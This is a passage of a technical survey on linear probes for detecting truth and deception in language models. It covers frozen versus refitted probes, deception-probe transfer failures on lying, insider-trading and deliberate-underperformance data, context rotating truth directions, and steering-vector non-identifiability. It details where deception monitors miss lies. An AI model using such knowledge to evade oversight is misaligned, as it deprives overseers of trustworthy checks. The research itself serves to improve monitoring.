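### Refitted and frozen probes

Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals, without changing the model's weights. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14 wordings. For comparison, Jayabahu also refitted a separate probe for each of those 14, using ally trials under that wording.

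On rival trials, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The activations were identical, so the whole gap comes from the probes, even though the refitted probes' scores alone make it look as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth.

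Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it, because the frozen direction can stop measuring information that is still there. Jayabahu took probes fitted on both roles in a task where the prompt states the bit and applied them, without refitting, to a task where the model has to infer it. On a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the frozen probes scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

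### Why deception probes fail on new data

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B while it processed factual statements. Each probe learned to distinguish a system prompt that told the model to be honest from one that told it to deceive. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%.

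With the usual prompt pair, the probe scored 0.374 on one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the score to 0.697. Probes trained directly on the target data scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten data sets, so the activations contained the information, and the training contrast determined how much of it a probe detected. Using the best prompt pair for each data set raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose those pairs using the test labels, so 0.797 is an upper limit.

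The label in this kind of training is the instruction, not the lie. Jayabahu derived how often the two agree, when both instructions occur equally often and the deceptive one asks for a lie:

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d is the share of lies under each instruction. In the game, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives γ = 0.785. If a model always obeys, γ = 1, and the data can't distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector.

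Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built a data set to separate truth from expectation. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a false statement meets the expectation and a true one breaks it. They therefore label the true statements as lies. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on this set, close to guessing. Probes trained on this set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Perfect aliasing can explain the second score, because the statements in the set that break the expectation are exactly the true ones. A probe that learned to detect truth from this set would count true statements as lies, and so rank ordinary statements in reverse.

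Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all of their data sets together, and it did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists even where transfer between single data sets fails. They could also predict how well a probe would transfer, with R² = 0.98, from a cosine similarity weighted by the covariance of the test data, which is the correlation between two probes' scores on that data. Computing it requires a probe already trained on the target, so it can be used to explain a failure but not to anticipate one.

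The ordinary cosine between probe directions predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56), because activations hardly vary along most directions. This makes low cosines less convincing as evidence that truth and deception have several unrelated directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) counts cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cosines of 0.052 and 0.008 between directions for spontaneous and instructed deception. Both papers also found poor or uneven transfer, which is stronger evidence for unrelated directions than the cosines are.

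In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of the activation that transfers. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other data sets. Their alternative probes used only some of the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Deliberate underperformance |
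|---|---|---|---|
| trained on role-play, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| trained on the target data, 100 directions | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

A probe trained only on role-play came close to the target-trained probes when it used 8 to 15 well-chosen directions. But finding these directions took labelled target data, and they were not the ones the original probe relied on most. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read examples for each direction and rate how well it would generalise. The 19 directions with the top rating raised the first score to 0.881 but the last only to 0.662. The ratings used no target labels, but they did depend on the language model's understanding of deception.

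Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, reduced each activation to three numbers. They derived these from how a model's activations differ when it plays characters such as a spin doctor or a fact checker. Probes on these numbers transferred better than probes on raw activations for most pairs of data sets. Choosing the characters is a form of supervision, as is choosing the scrambling transformations for speech.

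A probe can also transfer well without separating the property from its context. A deception probe in *Rift* (2026) scored 1.000 on all six transfers between subject areas, but the prompts in every area shared one template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Testing across subject areas can't rule this out, because the template stays the same.

### How context moves the truth direction

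A direction's meaning can also change within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions without prior conversation. They then inserted a short exchange in which the user declares opposite day and the model gives two wrong answers. On new questions, the direction ranked wrong answers above right ones. This is another case of the ally problem, because without the exchange the factual answer is always the answer the model should give.

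Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, which gave a more robust direction. They tested it after replaying conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or makes claims about chakras. Scores on generic science questions stayed roughly the same, but the ranking reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%.

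The XOR example shows why adding one kind of context was not enough. Let C₁ record whether it is opposite day, and C₂ whether the conversation has drawn the model into a role that reverses its answers on the topic. If C₂ = 0 throughout the training data, P and P XOR C₂ agree on every sample, however much C₁ varies. The reversal was much weaker after stories that were clearly fiction. In some cases, adding the same direction to the activations had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

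Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much context rotates such directions. For each statement, they had a model write one completion that supports it and one that refutes it, with and without a relevant text in the prompt. The "truth vector" is the activation for the true completion minus that for the false one. Across four models, the vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them stayed level or grew again.

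Texts that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the vector more than texts that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting texts turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did, while agreeing texts turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than random text.

These angles don't separate truth from agreement with the statement. The true completion supports a true statement and refutes a false one. Swapping "true" and "false" for one statement reverses both of its vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the angles would be exactly the same if the vectors ran from refuting to supporting completions. Context may therefore be rotating the representation of truth, of agreement or of both.

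### Steering vectors that behave alike

*Steering* is an intervention that tests what a direction does. It adds a vector αv to the activations at one layer, where α sets the strength. Researchers usually compute v as the average difference between activations for prompts with more and with less of some trait, such as politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the resulting behaviour can't show that v is the direction of the trait.

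1. For small changes, the model's output scores o for the possible next tokens change almost linearly, o ≈ o₀ + αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the activation.
2. Suppose that J ignores some direction v₀, so Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv.
3. The same is true of v + βv₀ for every number β, so infinitely many vectors produce the same output.

Success at steering is no evidence that a vector is good for reading a trait. If an activation consists of two numbers and the output depends only on the first, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer the model identically. They differ greatly as probes, because the reading from (1, 5) depends mostly on the second number, which doesn't affect the output.

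The proof requires a direction that J maps to zero for every prompt. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per number in the activation. Because it has far more rows than columns, its shape doesn't guarantee that such a direction exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions matter in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they computed these numbers from the activations for 200 prompts, and 200 samples can't vary in more than 199 dimensions. The estimate also describes where activations vary, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved a link between this and the directions J maps to zero.

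In the main experiment, they changed v by adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1, then compared how strongly the outputs showed the trait with and without this change. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two samples of 100 outputs from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the added vector had almost no detectable effect.

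Whether this result is informative depends on the length of v, which the paper doesn't give. The vector v is an average difference, not rescaled to length 1, so it could be much longer than the addition. If its length is 10, the addition turns it by 5.7 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5%. The two vectors are then nearly the same, so even an important direction would pass the test. If its length is 1, the addition turns it by 45 degrees, and the result is informative.

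A further test used perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measured the change in the output scores. The perpendicular vector changed the scores by 85% to 105% as much as v did in Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama, so the models clearly do not ignore these directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the change was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the scores under v and under a separate random vector, but unrelated vectors would give the same result. If two vectors have equally large, perpendicular effects on the scores, the distance between the results is √2 times either effect, and the ratio is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. For formality in Llama, perpendicular effects of 119 and 64 would give a distance of √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, and the measured distance was 137.

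They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, yet their effects on sentiment differed by only d = 0.19. Very different vectors may steer equally well, but a simpler explanation is that neither changed sentiment much. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if it raised sentiment strongly, the equally valid opposite vector would lower it. Comparing both with unsteered outputs would show which explanation is right, but the tables of trait scores compare steered outputs only with each other.

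In another experiment, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should make d smaller. Their logical point holds wherever a model ignores some direction, but the experiments don't show how common that is.

### Five tests and their blind spots

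These cases suggest five ways to test a separation: using samples on which competing readings disagree, training a fresh probe to detect leakage, swapping codes, changing the correlation and freezing the decoder. The table shows the results of several of these tests on the two fair bits, assuming that the test recordings have labels for both factors. Fresh probes are trained to predict the word from the property code and the voice from the context code, and the table shows the higher of the two accuracies.

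| Property code | Context code | Voice classifier fitted on "yes", frozen, tested on "no" | Fresh probe for the other factor | Fresh probe, with the code's own factor fixed | Swapped codes give the right recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | C | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| P XOR C | C | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| P | P XOR C | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| the whole recording | C | 0% to 100% | 100% | 100% | depends on the decoder |
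| P | the whole recording | 100% | 100% | 100% | depends on the decoder |

Labels other than the intended one can fit the training data equally well, such as the prescribed answer for a truth probe. Testers can list these labels in advance and collect samples on which they differ from the intended one. Testing on those samples catches a code or probe that follows the wrong label, as the 0% in the table shows. The number of samples needed depends on Jayabahu's agreement rate γ, the fraction of samples on which two labels agree. Finding 25 samples on which they disagree takes about 100 samples at γ = 0.75, 500 at 0.95 and 2,500 at 0.99. The test misses labels that nobody listed, as in the conversations about chakras. It also misses leakage, since a probe can read the voice correctly from a code that also holds the words. For deception, the test needs labelled lies, which may not exist for a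 model that nobody has caught lying.

One test for leakage freezes the codes and trains a new classifier to predict the other factor from each code, as Elazar and Goldberg did. This detects plain copies but misses both XOR codes. Holding the code's own factor constant, as the conditional penalties do, detects the XOR codes too and avoids false alarms when the factors are correlated. For example, among recordings of voice A, P XOR C equals C, so a probe can read the word from it. The test still misses information that the chosen type of probe can't read, and any context without labels. An empty code also passes, so one has to check that each code predicts its own factor.

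A swap test decodes the property code of one sample with the context code of another, then checks for the voice of the first and the words of the second. If the property code is P XOR C, the voice comes out wrong whenever the two words differ, so pairing samples with the same word would hide the error. The judge must be independent of the trained encoders, which may share the error. The test misses information copied into the wrong code if the decoder ignores it and, in a language model, any difference that doesn't change the output.

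Funke and colleagues, and Hu and Chen, tested under a weaker or reversed correlation between the property and its context. This test detects a classifier that relies on the context, but it misses leakage that the classifier doesn't use, as when a code also contains the words but the classifier reads only the voice. It also covers only the correlation that changed. In *Rift*, for example, the subject area varied while the template stayed the same.

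**A frozen decoder** is a readout of the code, such as a probe, that is fitted once and applied unchanged under every condition. A readout refitted for each word would recover the voice from P XOR C perfectly for both words, by reversing its rule for "no". A frozen readout exposes the reversal. It is best to report both scores. If only the frozen readout fails, the information is still there but the code's meaning has changed. If only the refitted one fails, as with the 0.080, the new training data probably allowed a wrong reading. If both fail, the information may be gone, or both readouts may have learned the same wrong label. Only samples on which the right and wrong labels differ can distinguish those two cases.
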